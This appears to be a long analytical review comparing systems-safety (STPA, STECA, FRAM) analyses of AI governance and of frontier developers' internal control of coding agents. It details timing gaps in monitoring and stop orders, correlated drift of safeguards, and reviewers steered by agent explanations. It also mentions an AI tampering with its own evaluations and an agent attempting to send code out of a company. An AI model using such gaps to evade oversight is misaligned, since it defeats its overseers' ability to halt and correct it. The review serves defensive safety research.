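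### From the global public to the citizen

The author describes levels that stack roughly like this:

```
                        GLOBAL PUBLIC
                              |
     STATES: United States (6 bodies), China (3), EU (2), others
                              |
                       CAPITAL MARKETS
                              |
  OPEN-WEIGHT ----- FRONTIER LABORATORIES ----- APPLICATION
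  PUBLISHERS                  |                 COMPANIES
                      COMPUTE PROVIDERS
                              |
                    INFORMATION PLATFORMS
                              |
     LABOUR MINISTRIES, EDUCATION, INFORMATION REGULATORS
                              |
               WORKERS, CONSUMERS AND CITIZENS
```

The top level is the worldwide public, which ccabos calls the global polity and treats as the source of legitimacy for most of the controllers below. The states come next. In the United States, Congress passes laws, the Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports, the Treasury handles sanctions and tax, the Federal Trade Commission enforces competition law, the AI Safety Institute evaluates models, and the national security agencies classify research and designate threats. In China, the party leadership sets the strategy, the Ministry of Industry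 and Information Technology runs industrial policy, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates content and approves models. The EU's controllers are the Commission, with its AI Office, and the member states. Britain, Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and several others form a looser group, whose cooperation determines whether the larger states' measures have any effect.

Shareholders, private funds, state investment funds and lenders are one level below the states, and they decide which laboratories can afford to train frontier models. There are perhaps a dozen such laboratories worldwide, and they buy computing power from the chip designers, chip factories, cloud companies and electricity suppliers on the level below. Beside the laboratories are open-weight publishers, most of them Chinese, which release models that anyone can download, and application companies, which build products on other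 firms' models. Information platforms distribute what people make with those products. Labour ministries, education systems and information regulators deal with the effects on the people at the bottom of the diagram.

In the diagram, money and rules flow down, while capability claims, incident reports and employment statistics flow up. When these upward channels fail, public anger flows up instead.

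In most control structure diagrams, a higher position means more authority. Here it partly reflects who pays whom, so laboratories are above chip makers because they pay them. But in one of the author's scenarios, chip and cloud companies decide which laboratories get capacity, which means suppliers control customers placed above them. The public is at both ends of the diagram, as the source of legitimacy and as the people who live with the results. The 14 kinds of controller do not include courts or insurers, which Leveson and Sourbut both include.

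Some of the 14 may not be controllers. In the chapter on religion, ccabos sets three conditions for a control loop: the controller has the authority to give orders, the controlled process normally responds to them, and some signal comes back. Influence alone doesn't count. An investor with a board seat might meet these conditions, but an open-weight publisher would not, because it limits what other laboratories can charge by giving away a competing product, and nobody is obliged to respond. Leveson and Thomas use "control" more broadly, so including these publishers is defensible, but ccabos doesn't explain the change of standard.

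### A scale of reasons to comply

The author's main addition to STPA is a scale of seven "rungs". *Justificatory Rungs*, another chapter of the book, starts from a problem STPA doesn't address directly: an order can reach its recipient and have no effect because the recipient doesn't accept the reason behind it. For instance, a scientist's data may not persuade a believer. Each rung is a different kind of reason. The last column of the table applies the scale to the invented regulator's order to hold back an AI model.

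| Rung | What makes people accept a claim or an order | What the regulator might say |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Force or threats | "Hold the model or we will close your data centre." |
| 1 | The speaker's authority, tradition or group loyalty | "Hold it because we are the regulator." |
| 2 | Consistency with rules that both sides accept | "You agreed to a hold at this test score, and your model reached it." |
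| 3 | A test that could have proved the claim wrong | "In our trial, the model gave usable help in making a pathogen." |
| 4 | Agreement among many studies and methods | "Five teams using different methods found the same thing." |
| 5 | Judgement about where each method works and how to combine them | "The tests conflict, and this is why we trust the slower ones more." |
| 6 | Open discussion among the people affected, on fair terms | "The people who would bear the risk helped decide how much is acceptable." |

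The analyst tags each arrow with the rung at which it operates. Each controller also gets a claimed rung, the standard it appeals to in public, and an operating rung, the standard it actually uses.

The author then looks for three patterns. In an asymmetric loop, orders and feedback rest on different kinds of reason, as when a bishop rules by authority and dismisses evidence of abuse as disloyalty. The remedy is an independent channel that brings evidence directly to the top. In claimed-rung inflation, an institution claims a higher standard than it meets, like a one-party state that calls itself a people's democracy. It can lower its claim or meet the standard. In cross-loop imposition, an institution with authority in one field tries to settle a question in another, as when a church rules on a scientific matter. The remedy is a forum suited to the question.

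ccabos acknowledges that the scale is "openly normative", since it ranks deliberation above force, while STPA doesn't rank controllers. The scale is also not a general STPA tool. According to ccabos, the tags add nothing in an engineering system where everyone already relies on tests and measurements.

### The five mismatches

Tagging the AI diagram produces five mismatches, marked M1 to M5 at the boundaries where they occur.

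M1 concerns safety frameworks, in which laboratories say which dangers they will test for and when they will hold back a model. These documents read as if the company were binding itself on behalf of humanity, which is a rung-6 claim. In practice, the company binds only itself and can amend the document whenever it likes. According to ccabos, no outside party can enforce it, but recent laws on frontier AI weaken that claim. The framework therefore operates at rung 1, which ccabos says can happen even when its writers are sincere. The harm is that the public trusts the stronger claim and loses a little of that trust with each amendment.

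M2 is between laboratories and their investors. Money goes down to the laboratory after financial checks, at rung 3. Evidence about the models comes back at rung 1, because the laboratory chooses the benchmarks and writes the accompanying story. A dissatisfied fund can refuse to invest, but a competing fund may then finance the same laboratory on easier terms. Funding rounds come quarterly while safety frameworks change yearly, and ccabos expects the funding schedule to prevail.

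M3 is about timing. An application company can put a new model to work within weeks, while employment statistics arrive quarterly or annually and retraining programmes take years to change. Figures showing that a group of workers has lost its jobs therefore arrive too late to help that group. If this keeps happening, people stop relying on the statistics, and the correction comes through political backlash, which the author places at rung 0.

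M4 concerns incidents, such as a dangerous ability that testers discover late or a case of misuse after release. The laboratory has its own logs and test results, which are rung-3 evidence. Regulators and journalists get the laboratory's account, which they have to accept largely on its authority. Published model cards (documents describing a model's abilities and limits) can make this loop look closed when it isn't.

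M5 is a blind spot in competition law. Authorities in the United States, Europe and China look for concentration mainly in mergers and in the conduct of dominant firms. ccabos argues that much of the concentration in AI comes from long exclusive contracts between cloud companies and laboratories, from bundled chip sales, and from old rights to connect data centres to the electricity grid. These arrangements don't trigger merger reviews because they aren't mergers.

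Some of the labels fit badly. The author calls M5 a case of cross-loop imposition, which would mean extending power into someone else's field, but a competition authority that never looks at compute contracts is failing to use power where it may be needed. M2 is supposed to be an asymmetric loop, but it reverses the usual case, in which the bishop receives evidence and rejects it. The investor in M2 never gets independent evidence. *Justificatory Rungs* allows for both directions. The author's summary gives no pattern for M3.

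### How a safety framework becomes ceremonial

One of the nine loss scenarios combines M1 and M2. In an invented case that follows the steps in the author's account, a laboratory's framework forbids releasing any model that passes a certain hacking test until a safeguard works. A competitor releases a similar model before the safeguard is finished, and a funding round is about to begin. The laboratory raises the threshold and releases its model. In the handbook's format, the unsafe control action would be "Laboratory raises its release threshold when a model has passed the hacking test and no safeguard works". This can happen because the people who set the threshold also gain from the release, and investors know little beyond what the laboratory tells them. After several such amendments, the framework is still in place but no longer prevents any release.

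ccabos proposes separate remedies for these causes. The laboratory can admit that its framework is a voluntary commitment which it may change. A law can require an independent body to evaluate models before release, so that investors and the public no longer depend on benchmarks the laboratory chose. The people responsible for safety can work separately from those responsible for sales. A new legal form of company could let a public official, such as a state attorney general, enforce the company's mission, since ccabos doesn't expect shareholders ever to sue over it.

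These remedies fit the causes well, but the most important one is incomplete because the author doesn't say whether a bad evaluation would block the release. If it wouldn't, the evaluator would have information but little power, like the FDA's surveillance office in the Vioxx case. The author also chooses an unexpected main loss, laboratories' ability to give credible assurances, and treats any unsafe release as secondary. An analyst who started from physical harm would put the unsafe release first and might ask for different remedies, such as a power to withdraw a model already in use.

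### How a legal threshold goes stale

In another scenario, a legislature passes a law for models above a fixed level of computing power or capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. According to the author, who gives no source, the amount needed falls by a factor of three or four every year. If a law applies to models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, and the amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor *f* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs only

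10^26 / *f*^*t*

calculations to reach the ability that legislators had in mind. After five years, that is 1/243 of the threshold if *f* is 3, and 1/1,024 if *f* is 4. A developer could train such a model without coming near the limit. A model that does reach the limit might be far more capable than the legislators imagined.

The fault is in the regulator's process model, in which the threshold stays fixed although the technology has changed. Updating the threshold takes a new law, and the new threshold may be out of date by the time that law passes. The author therefore proposes rules that expire unless the legislature renews them, thresholds that follow a published benchmark, and a standing body that can adjust them after public consultation. Securities regulators already change margin and capital requirements without new legislation.

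Computing power and capability need different treatment, but the author treats them alike. Better algorithms make a compute threshold outdated. A rule about usable help in making a pathogen stays relevant as algorithms improve, but somebody has to test for that ability. If laboratories design the benchmark or choose how to run it, the regulator will depend on them for evidence, just as investors do in M2.

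### The other seven scenarios

| Scenario | How it comes about | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| A few firms control AI infrastructure | Long contracts tie up chips, cloud capacity and grid connections, so smaller firms can't enter | Reserve some advanced chips for smaller buyers; review long contracts as well as mergers |
| Workers lose jobs faster than help arrives | Entry-level work disappears before the statistics show it | Benefits that rise automatically with an index of displaced tasks; benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |
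| Owners keep the gains from AI | No controller has the task of sharing gains across the economy | A public dividend, a tax on running AI models, wage top-ups, or state investment in AI |
| Free models stop limiting prices | Governments ban open weights, investors abandon their publishers, or Chinese laboratories stop releasing them | Publish the gap between open and closed models and aim to keep it within 12 months |
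| Competition over chips leads to war | The United States and China each read the other's defensive building as preparation for attack | Unofficial talks, chip factories in more places, and eventually international inspections |
| China's leaders get filtered evidence | Chinese laboratories report what fits the party's mission, and no outside channel corrects them | Shared inspections; Western test results that Chinese analysts can also read |
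| People stop trusting information | AI content outgrows the means of checking it, and nobody measures the overall problem | Signatures added by cameras and model providers; regular measurement of how often they fail |

The author sorts the remedies into four overlapping phases over twelve years. The first phase, up to month 18, is for measurement: the gap between open and closed models, failures to trace where content came from, displaced tasks, and shared technical terms for talks with China. A research institute or foundation could start this work without a new law. Rules come between months 12 and 48, larger institutional changes between months 36 and 84, and the slowest projects, including international inspections, between months 60 and 144. Governments could easily cancel most of the early measures, but withdrawing from an inspection agreement might look like a threat.

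The schedule makes sense for benefits tied to an index, since somebody has to build the index first. It makes less sense for safety evaluations, which are in the second phase even though they don't require any of the four measurements. If new models go into use within weeks, as the author says, a remedy that arrives in the fourth year is slow.

This plan does not address M4. None of the nine scenarios follows an incident that a laboratory failed to disclose, and none of the remedies would require incident reporting. Evaluation before release wouldn't reveal what happens afterwards. For readers concerned with AI safety, this is the most important gap in the analysis, because the author identified the missing feedback but proposed nothing to restore it.

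### What the wide boundary brings in and leaves out

The diagram's main strength is including actors who seldom appear in discussions of AI safety. An investor can affect a release date without giving any order about safety. A chip maker's allocation for next year can determine who can train a frontier model. Investors and chip makers would both be outside the boundary of the two company diagrams, and Sourbut gives neither its own box.

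Because the diagram covers so much, it shows almost no internal structure for the deployed model. The model appears mostly as something that laboratories release and application companies package, with no separate agent, monitoring team or shutdown mechanism. The diagram therefore has no box for an AI that tampers with its own evaluations, as in Sourbut's examples. None of the nine scenarios involves a developer losing control of its model.

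Most of the losses are economic or political. STPA allows this, and ccabos acknowledges that someone who doesn't mind concentrated ownership will have little use for the remedies against it. But the choice of losses can reverse a recommendation. For ccabos, the suppression of open-weight models is the worst thing that could happen in the market for models, because open models keep prices down. In the hold order example, publishing the weights made a dangerous model impossible to recall. The same release can prevent one loss and cause another, and ccabos proposes a forum to weigh misuse against prices. But the goal of keeping open models within 12 months of the best closed ones already decides much of that question.

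### Do the findings come from the diagram or the scale?

*STPA and STAMP* explains that an analyst can't derive the rung tags from the way a system divides into parts and has to collect them separately. The mismatches therefore depend on a second set of judgements, which other analysts might make differently. The paper places political backlash, including backlash through elections, at rung 0, but someone else might put a free election much closer to rung 6. A laboratory's benchmark results could also count as rung-3 evidence from a tester with a conflict of interest, in which case M2 is a test that lacks independence rather than a mismatch between rungs. The paper doesn't report any check of whether other people would tag the arrows the same way.

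Most of the findings do not depend on the tags. M3 is a control action that comes too late, one of STPA's four standard faults. M4 is missing feedback. M5 is a process model that covers mergers but leaves out contracts. An analyst can find M2 by asking who produces the information in an upward arrow and what they stand to gain. The outdated legal threshold can also be identified without assigning a rung. Even for M1, an ordinary diagram would show that nothing above the laboratory enforces its framework, if the analyst had drawn the courts and regulators that might. The scale adds the comparison between the company's public claim and its actual practice, and the prediction that trust will fall as people notice the difference.

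Other parts of the same book support this. In *Control Structures in Social Systems*, ccabos lists four dangerous patterns, and only one uses the scale. The others are a controller that judges its own case, a leadership that hears only from sources it controls, and a measure that has replaced the goal it was meant to track. M1 fits the first of these, and M2 and M4 involve information from an interested source. The chapter on religion also notes, without using any rungs, that a church's central authority hears mainly from its own appointees, who have reasons to report that all is well. Leveson and Thomas devote a chapter of their handbook to organisational and social analysis, so STPA doesn't need the scale to analyse institutions.

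The diagram alone doesn't explain the chapter's findings. It can prompt an analyst to ask what a competition authority monitors, but the analyst has to know about exclusive compute contracts to see that the authority is missing them. The chapter doesn't distinguish what the author learned by drawing the diagram from what the author or others already knew.

The remedies draw more on the scale. In *Architectural Remedies*, ccabos finds that thirteen reforms in other institutions all add an independent channel of evidence that bypasses the existing hierarchy. Mandatory evaluation of AI models and international inspection of data centres follow the same pattern. This approach may be a good one, since outside auditors and independent prosecutors exist for similar reasons, but the evidence for it is uneven. One of the thirteen reforms is supported by a comparison, with ccabos reporting that scientific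 studies replicate at substantially higher rates when researchers register their plans in advance. Other examples are weaker. The author credits West Germany's stable democracy after 1949 to its new constitution, although defeat, occupation and economic recovery had also changed the country. The chapter on AI ends by promising that any remedy adopted will work as predicted, because the prediction comes from the system's structure. STPA doesn't justify that confidence, because a loss scenario describes one way harm could happen, and blocking it can leave other ways open or create new ones.

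## Diagrams drawn inside the developer

The political-economy diagram shows each frontier laboratory as a single box, so it can't show who inside the company could stop a model or what that person would know at the time. Carlucci and colleagues look inside a company whose staff use an AI agent to write and change the company's own code, and ask how those staff could lose control. They define loss of control as staff no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. For example, the company has lost control if a dangerous change does its damage within a day but takes a week to undo. Ordinary bugs and security lapses count only when they contribute to that state.

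The team considered estimating probabilities, as SaferAI has done for cyberattacks, but there is no agreed way to break loss of control into steps, no past catastrophe to count, and no mature test of whether a model is inclined to cause one. Fault trees and similar methods were also unsuitable, because they trace an accident to a broken part or a clear triggering event, and control may be lost gradually. The team chose STECA to look for gaps in the company's plan, STPA to find unsafe orders, and FRAM to study how routine work can weaken safeguards even when nobody breaks them.

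### A plan assembled from public documents

STECA starts from a concept of operations, a document that sets out who will run a system, what powers they will have and what information they will receive. Fleming (2015), in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, wanted a way to examine aerospace systems at this stage, because older hazard analysis works best late in development, when there are details to analyse. *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) gives an example of using an older method too early. One entry in a hazard table for a planned air traffic system is the failure of ground-based computer hardware. The table describes this hazard as "Self explanatory" and gives its cause as "Equipment Failure", which is true but doesn't help anyone design the system.

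Frontier AI developers don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic developer. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with risk reports, system cards (company documents on a model's abilities and tests), and two laws, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Their several-page document covers security, monitoring, code review, restrictions on the agent, and incident response. They left out bills that had not become law because these aren't binding yet.

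They also assumed that the generic developer follows practices so common that companies may not bother to mention them, then asked who configures and audits those practices. Without this assumption, the analysis would have reported a missing control whenever a company didn't mention one.

A drawback of combining several companies is that the resulting description may look more complete than any one company's documents. If one company names a safety officer and another doesn't, the generic developer still has one. Much of the detail about monitoring comes from only two firms. OpenAI supplied the time a review takes, and Anthropic supplied the number of cases its reviewers can read. An analyst judging a particular company should go back to that company's own publications.

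### Two passes through the evidence

In the first pass, the team used only company documents and enacted law. They recorded each control relationship as a row with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel. They labelled each element as explicitly stated, implied or absent, and left the absent ones blank.

Two statements from the concept of operations show the difference this makes. The first is that a small team reads a minority of the cases that automated monitoring flags and can escalate them. This gives a nearly complete row, because the document identifies the people, what they do, what they examine and where their information comes from. The second is that the company has "some capability to pause, restrict, or reroute model use" if confidence in the main model drops far enough. This gives a control action but no specific person or team to carry it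 out, and the documents do not specify whose confidence matters or what information would lower it.

The second pass compares the requirements from the first with outside evidence, including research on how oversight works in practice, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. The evidence can confirm that a company meets a requirement, show that it doesn't, or leave the answer unknown. For the pause, a former employee might identify the executive who decides or report that nobody has the authority. Without such evidence, the answer stays unknown, and the missing information becomes the subject of a specific request for disclosure.

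The paper explains this procedure but doesn't report how many requirements received each verdict. Its published findings therefore mainly cover what the documents specify, and a reader can't tell how often outside evidence contradicted the documents.

### What the documents leave out

The first pass produced 21 rows and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. Five of the 15 controllers are AI systems, such as a monitor that reads the agent's sessions. Four are pieces of infrastructure, such as the software that restricts access to sensitive files. The other six are people or teams, including code reviewers, incident investigators and an executive safety officer.

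The documents are most detailed about monitoring and enforcement, where the questions are mostly about whether a control is large or fast enough. An AI monitor flags suspicious sessions, a filter discards most of the warnings, and people read tens of cases a week, about 30 minutes after the activity ends. Whether this is adequate depends on what the filter discards and how much the agent can do in half an hour. OpenAI has reported about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations over five months. Anthropic has said it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models.

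The documents say much less about who makes policy and coordinates the controls. Four control actions have no named executor.

| Control action | What the documents do specify |
|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use | The model sometimes receives such access, and its access can grow over time |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | SB 53 requires this |
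| Pause or restrict a model, or give its work to a weaker trusted model or to people | The company has some ability to do this if confidence in the main model falls |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | SB 53 sets a deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |

Carlucci and colleagues consider the missing executor for risk assessments and quarterly summaries especially important, because the law requires this work and outsiders should be able to verify it. By their account of SB 53, the same applies to incident reports. A missing name makes it harder for an outsider to find out whether the person responsible has the necessary information and authority. It doesn't show that the company has broken the law, because a law can require a company to do something without specifying which employee must do it.

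The next finding is that the documents describe four mechanisms for enforcing policies but not who writes the policies. The mechanisms are access controls, a list of commands the agent may run without approval, automatic tests for changes that weaken security, and a restricted environment in which the agent runs (a sandbox). Engineers might request ten exceptions to the sandbox over a year, each for a good reason. Code reviewers judge changes one at a time, so they may approve all ten without anyone considering what the exceptions allow in combination.

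The documents let the safety officer authorise temporary use of a model inside the company before a full audit is complete, but they name nobody who must withdraw it when confidence falls. The team makes a stronger claim, that nobody has the power to reduce the model's use. This is less well supported, because in another row of its table the team lists the same officer as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling.

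The three findings also overlap, so adding them up counts two gaps twice. The missing power to withdraw a model is one of the four actions without an executor, and the missing author of the access policy appears both among those actions and among the enforcement mechanisms.

The table has another gap that the team's summary of patterns doesn't highlight. Five rows have no feedback channel, and two of them belong to the safety officer, who decides how far to scale and whether to allow use before an audit. The officer is named and has authority, but the documents don't specify what information those decisions are based on. The concept of operations also mentions advisory committees and board oversight, but none of these is among the 15 controllers, so the table shows nobody above the officer who could question a bad decision.

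All of these are gaps in the public record. Carlucci and colleagues say that a company may have an owner for each of these tasks and not have disclosed it. An auditor could settle many of the questions quickly by asking for the owner's name, the information that person receives, and an example of that person using the power. The findings show that an outsider can't check these controls from the published documents, so Carlucci and colleagues ask companies either to disclose the missing element or to explain why the structure works without it.

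### The developer diagram

For the STPA, the team drew a much simpler structure than the 21 rows. The control actions they analysed go down it as follows, and feedback goes back up.

```
       SAFETY AND SECURITY OVERSIGHT
           |                    |
           |                    |  stop the agent,
           v                    |  replace its output
    SOFTWARE ENGINEER           |
           |                    |
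           |  stop the agent,   |
           |  chat commands,    |
           |  permissions       |
           v                    v
                 CODING AGENT
                      |
                      |  write code,
                      v  run commands
               COMPANY CODEBASE
```

The agent is in the middle because the people above control it and it controls the code below. The engineer is also both a controller and a controlled process, but none of the seven control actions in the analysis is directed at the engineer. For instance, the analysis does not include an order from the oversight team telling the engineer to stop assigning a certain kind of task to the agent.

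The diagram doesn't show the gaps that STECA found, so someone who sees only the diagram would miss most of what the paper reports about governance. The diagram has no separate safety officer, and nobody in it writes the policies. The team did the two analyses in parallel because of practical constraints, but now recommends doing STECA first and using its results to build the STPA.

The team lists six losses, including the loss of intellectual property and of revenue. They consider the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code the most distinctive. Eight hazards can lead to these losses. For example, the safeguards may suit a less capable model than the one in use (H-4), or the agent may act faster than people can detect and intervene (H-6).

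For each hazard, the team sets constraints at three stages. For H-4, safeguards must match the model's abilities. If they don't, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If harm has occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what the model did and repair the damage, and may not restart the model until someone has validated the safeguards. The last stage requires somebody with the authority to halt the model and forbid a restart, and the public documents don't assign that kind of authority.

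The seven control actions yield 22 unsafe control actions. None is in STPA's category for actions that stop too soon or last too long. A temporary permission that nobody withdraws would fit there, although the entry for failing to reduce excessive permissions covers much of the same danger.

### A stop order that comes too late

The unsafe control action that Carlucci and colleagues discuss in most detail is an order from the oversight team to stop the agent after it has already produced harmful output. The order is correct, and it may work exactly as designed. Whether it comes in time depends on four periods, all of which matter from the moment the agent makes a harmful change:

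*t*(warning) + *t*(decision) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm)

The left side is the time it takes for a warning to reach the oversight team, the team to decide, and its order to take effect. The right side is the time until it is too late to prevent the harm by stopping the agent.

In an invented example, an agent works in consecutive half-hour sessions. Ten minutes into one session, it makes a dangerous change to the company's code. Monitoring begins when the session ends, 20 minutes later, and a person sees the warning 30 minutes after that. The oversight team takes 20 minutes to decide to stop the agent, and the order takes effect in one minute, 71 minutes after the change. But an engineer approved the change 40 minutes after it was made, and other programs immediately began to use it, so the order is 31 minutes late. It prevents the agent from making more changes but leaves the dangerous one in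 place.

Four of the team's general loss scenarios can produce this failure. The decision procedure may be slow, which lengthens *t*(decision). The warning may be delayed or lost, or it may be buried among routine data, either of which lengthens *t*(warning). Automated systems may also have picked up the harmful output before the order arrives, in which case *t*(harm) was too short.

These causes need different fixes. In the example, an oversight team that decided instantly would still stop the agent after 51 minutes, 11 minutes too late. Eliminating the 30-minute wait for a reviewer would cut the total to 41 minutes, still one minute too late. Holding every change until monitoring has finished would be more reliable, because a flagged change would stay out of the codebase while people decide. One of the team's constraints for H-6 has this effect, since it requires the company to slow the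 agent or hold its output whenever oversight can't keep up.

The table of unsafe control actions links the late stop order to excessive permissions, inadequate checking of the agent's output, and safeguards that don't match the model, but not to H-6, which describes the problem most directly. An engineer who searched the table for everything connected with H-6 would miss this case. Such omissions matter because the links between hazards and control actions are supposed to help companies decide what to repair first.

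The generic developer has other defences besides the late stop order. Its software can block some of the agent's actions as they happen, and people normally review code before it enters the shared codebase. The simple diagram puts these defences inside larger boxes, so a reader can't tell which work before a change takes effect and which work only afterwards. The timing of these defences determines how much harm a slow stop order can do.

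Making an agent easier to stop has risks. The list of unsafe control actions also includes stopping an agent that is working normally, which can interrupt an operation halfway and corrupt data. A false alarm can make staff less willing to issue or obey the next stop order. These risks are a reason to make stops easy to reverse, and perhaps to hold suspicious output before stopping the whole agent.

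### Other ways the controls could fail

The team used a language model to help generate about 250 loss scenarios, then grouped them into broader types. They report about 30 types, but their appendix table lists 35, sorted by where the control loop fails.

| Where the loop fails | Types | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| The controller has correct information but makes a bad decision | 10 | Stopping the agent would be costly; everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with the problem; staff have grown used to harmless warnings |
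| Information is missing, late or misleading | 9 | A signal is lost in routine data; a measurement is out of date; the company measures something related to safety but not safety itself |
| The right order doesn't reach the agent properly | 7 | The order goes to the wrong agent; another controller has to pass it on; a technical fault blocks it |
| The order arrives but the result is not what the controller expected | 9 | Other systems have already used the output; an abrupt stop leaves resources locked; a repair introduces new faults |

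Only some of these failures involve a technical breakdown. All the software may be working, and the oversight team and the engineer may both have seen the warning, but each expects the other to stop the agent. Better tests of the model wouldn't solve that. Someone would have to decide who acts first and what the other should do if the first doesn't respond.

Carlucci and colleagues don't rank these failures by likelihood or severity because that would require incident histories and workload data that companies don't publish. They have not confirmed that any of the failures occur in practice. A company could check its own controls against the list, starting where it has records.

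### How safeguards can drift

The team uses FRAM, which links activities rather than controllers, to ask whether normal variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous result even if nobody makes an obvious mistake. Their model has six activities. An engineer develops software with the agent, the agent writes and runs code, the company integrates the changes, and monitors review what happened. In the two background activities, one group provides computers and another sets policies and permissions. Integration combines the most varied information. The decision to accept a change depends on the engineer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the review rules and, if it arrives in time, the monitor's risk score.

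Policy affects all four main activities at once, which leads to the team's most important FRAM finding, correlated control drift. As people come to trust the agent, they grant more exceptions. They remove alert rules that have never caught anything. The number of code changes rises while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all reduce the margin of safety and respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and fatigue from false alarms.

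A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Suppose a dangerous change has to pass three independent checks, each of which catches 90% of such changes. The proportion that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. If each check declines to 80%, the proportion is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or eight in 1,000. Each check misses twice as many dangerous changes as before, but the whole system misses eight times as many. The real position could be worse, because checks are often not independent. The team notes that an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code.

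Drift also shows why the missing policy author in the STECA matters in practice. If nobody is responsible for the policies as a whole, nobody may notice that they have all become looser. In the FRAM model, however, the team assigns this activity to the safety team, leadership and the people responsible for platforms and security. This assumption is plausible, but it fills a gap deliberately left open in the STECA. A company applying the method should replace it with the actual owner, if there is one.

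The team describes three other patterns:

- **A new model:** the company upgrades the agent overnight, but the monitoring and review rules still fit the old one. Unlike drift, this creates a gap immediately.
- **Code that becomes its own standard:** the agent writes more and more of the code, tests and documentation. Later reviewers use these to judge what is normal, so a consistent bias in the agent's work can become part of the standard.
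- **Explanations that guide the reviewer:** the agent's account of a change accompanies the code. A reviewer who reads it first may check whether the code does what the agent claims, without asking independently whether the change is safe. More time would not necessarily help, since the explanation can influence a careful reviewer too.

Leveson's theory also allows for gradual decline. Barrett and colleagues cite her observations that organisations grow complacent when no accidents occur, and that a controller's beliefs can become outdated as the process changes. They recommend regular audits and a formal check whenever somebody changes the system. The STPA by Carlucci and colleagues also includes staff who get used to warnings. FRAM adds an account of how several safeguards can weaken together because they share policies and pressures.

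FRAM fits this subject imperfectly. Analysts are supposed to observe how people really work, but the team had access only to published descriptions of how work is meant to happen. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it can't account for an agent that deliberately works against its controls. It normally treats technology as predictable too, an assumption the team had to drop because an AI agent's output varies as much as a person's and is produced at machine speed. The team discarded two candidate patterns, one because the existing controls made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary matter of software quality. That makes the remaining four more credible as hypotheses, but no observations show how common or serious they are.

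The findings show a need for two kinds of disclosure. A description of the company's controls could show who holds a power and what information they receive, but revealing drift requires measurements over time. Carlucci and colleagues suggest reporting monitoring coverage, the time from alert to intervention, the number of AI-written changes compared with the reviewers available, and the number and age of exceptions. They propose summaries for the public and full data for an auditor bound by confidentiality, since some of these figures could expose weaknesses. Repeated reports would be especially useful, because a company with 50 exceptions may be getting safer if it had 100 the year before, or less safe if it had ten.

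### A narrower analysis of one AI company

Mylius's two diagrams, which cover only leaks of a company's code, divide the safeguards more finely than the developer diagram does. They show separate monitors, a human auditor, a "blue team" that maintains the safeguards and can shut down the deployment, and a software layer that passes work between them. The detail makes it easier to see which person or program receives a warning, but the diagrams show less about who sets company policy.

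His most useful case for comparison is another late shutdown. The blue team detects an attempt to send code out of the company but delays because an important research project is under way. Its members believe they can manage the danger by watching the agent more closely. They also lack the authority to overrule the research leaders, and the people making the decision underestimate the harm a leak would do. Faster monitoring would make little difference here, because the team already knows about the attempt and needs the power to stop the project.

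This fills a gap in the later paper. Carlucci and colleagues include a loss scenario in which a controller knows the safe action but would face negative consequences for taking it. They link this scenario to an oversight team that never stops the agent and to an engineer who stops it late, but not to an oversight team that stops it late. An analyst who considered only the causes they list for the team's late stop order would therefore look for slow procedures and missing information, and could overlook pressure from research leaders.

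Mylius groups causes as human, organisational, operational, technical or feedback-related, and a single scenario can involve several. For example, if a command to erase the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, the bug is a technical cause, and the lack of a check that the memory is gone is a feedback-related one. Fixing the bug would deal with this instance, while adding the check would also catch erasures that fail for other reasons.

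Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The evidence is suggestive. His analysis made explicit several factors that the original safety argument for the scenario had not addressed, but that argument was a sketch and was never meant to be exhaustive. He doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these factors. A fair test would compare what analysts using different methods find when given the same system and the same amount of time.

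He proposes a trial that comes close to this. One or two people at an AI company would spend a few weeks learning STPA, interview staff who know the system, and analyse one threat. They would compare the results with the company's existing list of risks and record the cost. The trial could also correct the diagram, since the staff would know which controls exist and which are only in the documents.

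### A general loop for finding causes

Barrett and colleagues analyse a single control loop, the most general of the three models. The human controller sends commands to the process containing the AI through an actuator, which might install new restrictions or shut the system down, and receives information back through a sensor. Management and regulators appear only as a source of the limits the controller is supposed to enforce.

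The team goes around this loop and lists what could go wrong at each point. The controller may have no adequate safety limits to enforce, or may relax good ones because nothing bad has happened yet. It may underestimate the AI and use safeguards that are too weak, or overestimate the AI and rely on it for work it can't do. Both misjudgments are errors in the controller's process model, but they need different responses.

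Dependence is an especially important cause in a company that uses AI for its own research. People may recognise that they should take a system offline but be unwilling to do so because they depend on it. The dependence can be economic, operational, political or, if managers have staked their reputations on the project, psychological. Mylius's blue team faces economic dependence. The longer a company uses an agent, the more work may stop when the agent does, so a shutdown that was easy in the first month could be very expensive a few years later.

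If an AI acts faster than people can respond, they have to predict what it will do and set limits beforehand, and those predictions may be poor when the system is complex. In the case of the late stop order, reacting faster may eventually not be enough, and the company will then need controls that take effect before the agent acts.

Barrett and colleagues describe their table of causes as preliminary and incomplete, and they did not compare it with tables based on other methods. Many of the general causes applied in their intelligence-agency example. In the developer diagram, the table could help analyze the link between the oversight team and the agent, but it can't show whether the oversight team answers to anyone else. The analysis also doesn't cover several AIs working together or AI systems that help the human controller, both of which are present in Carlucci and colleagues' generic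 developer.

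## Comparing levels, actors and links

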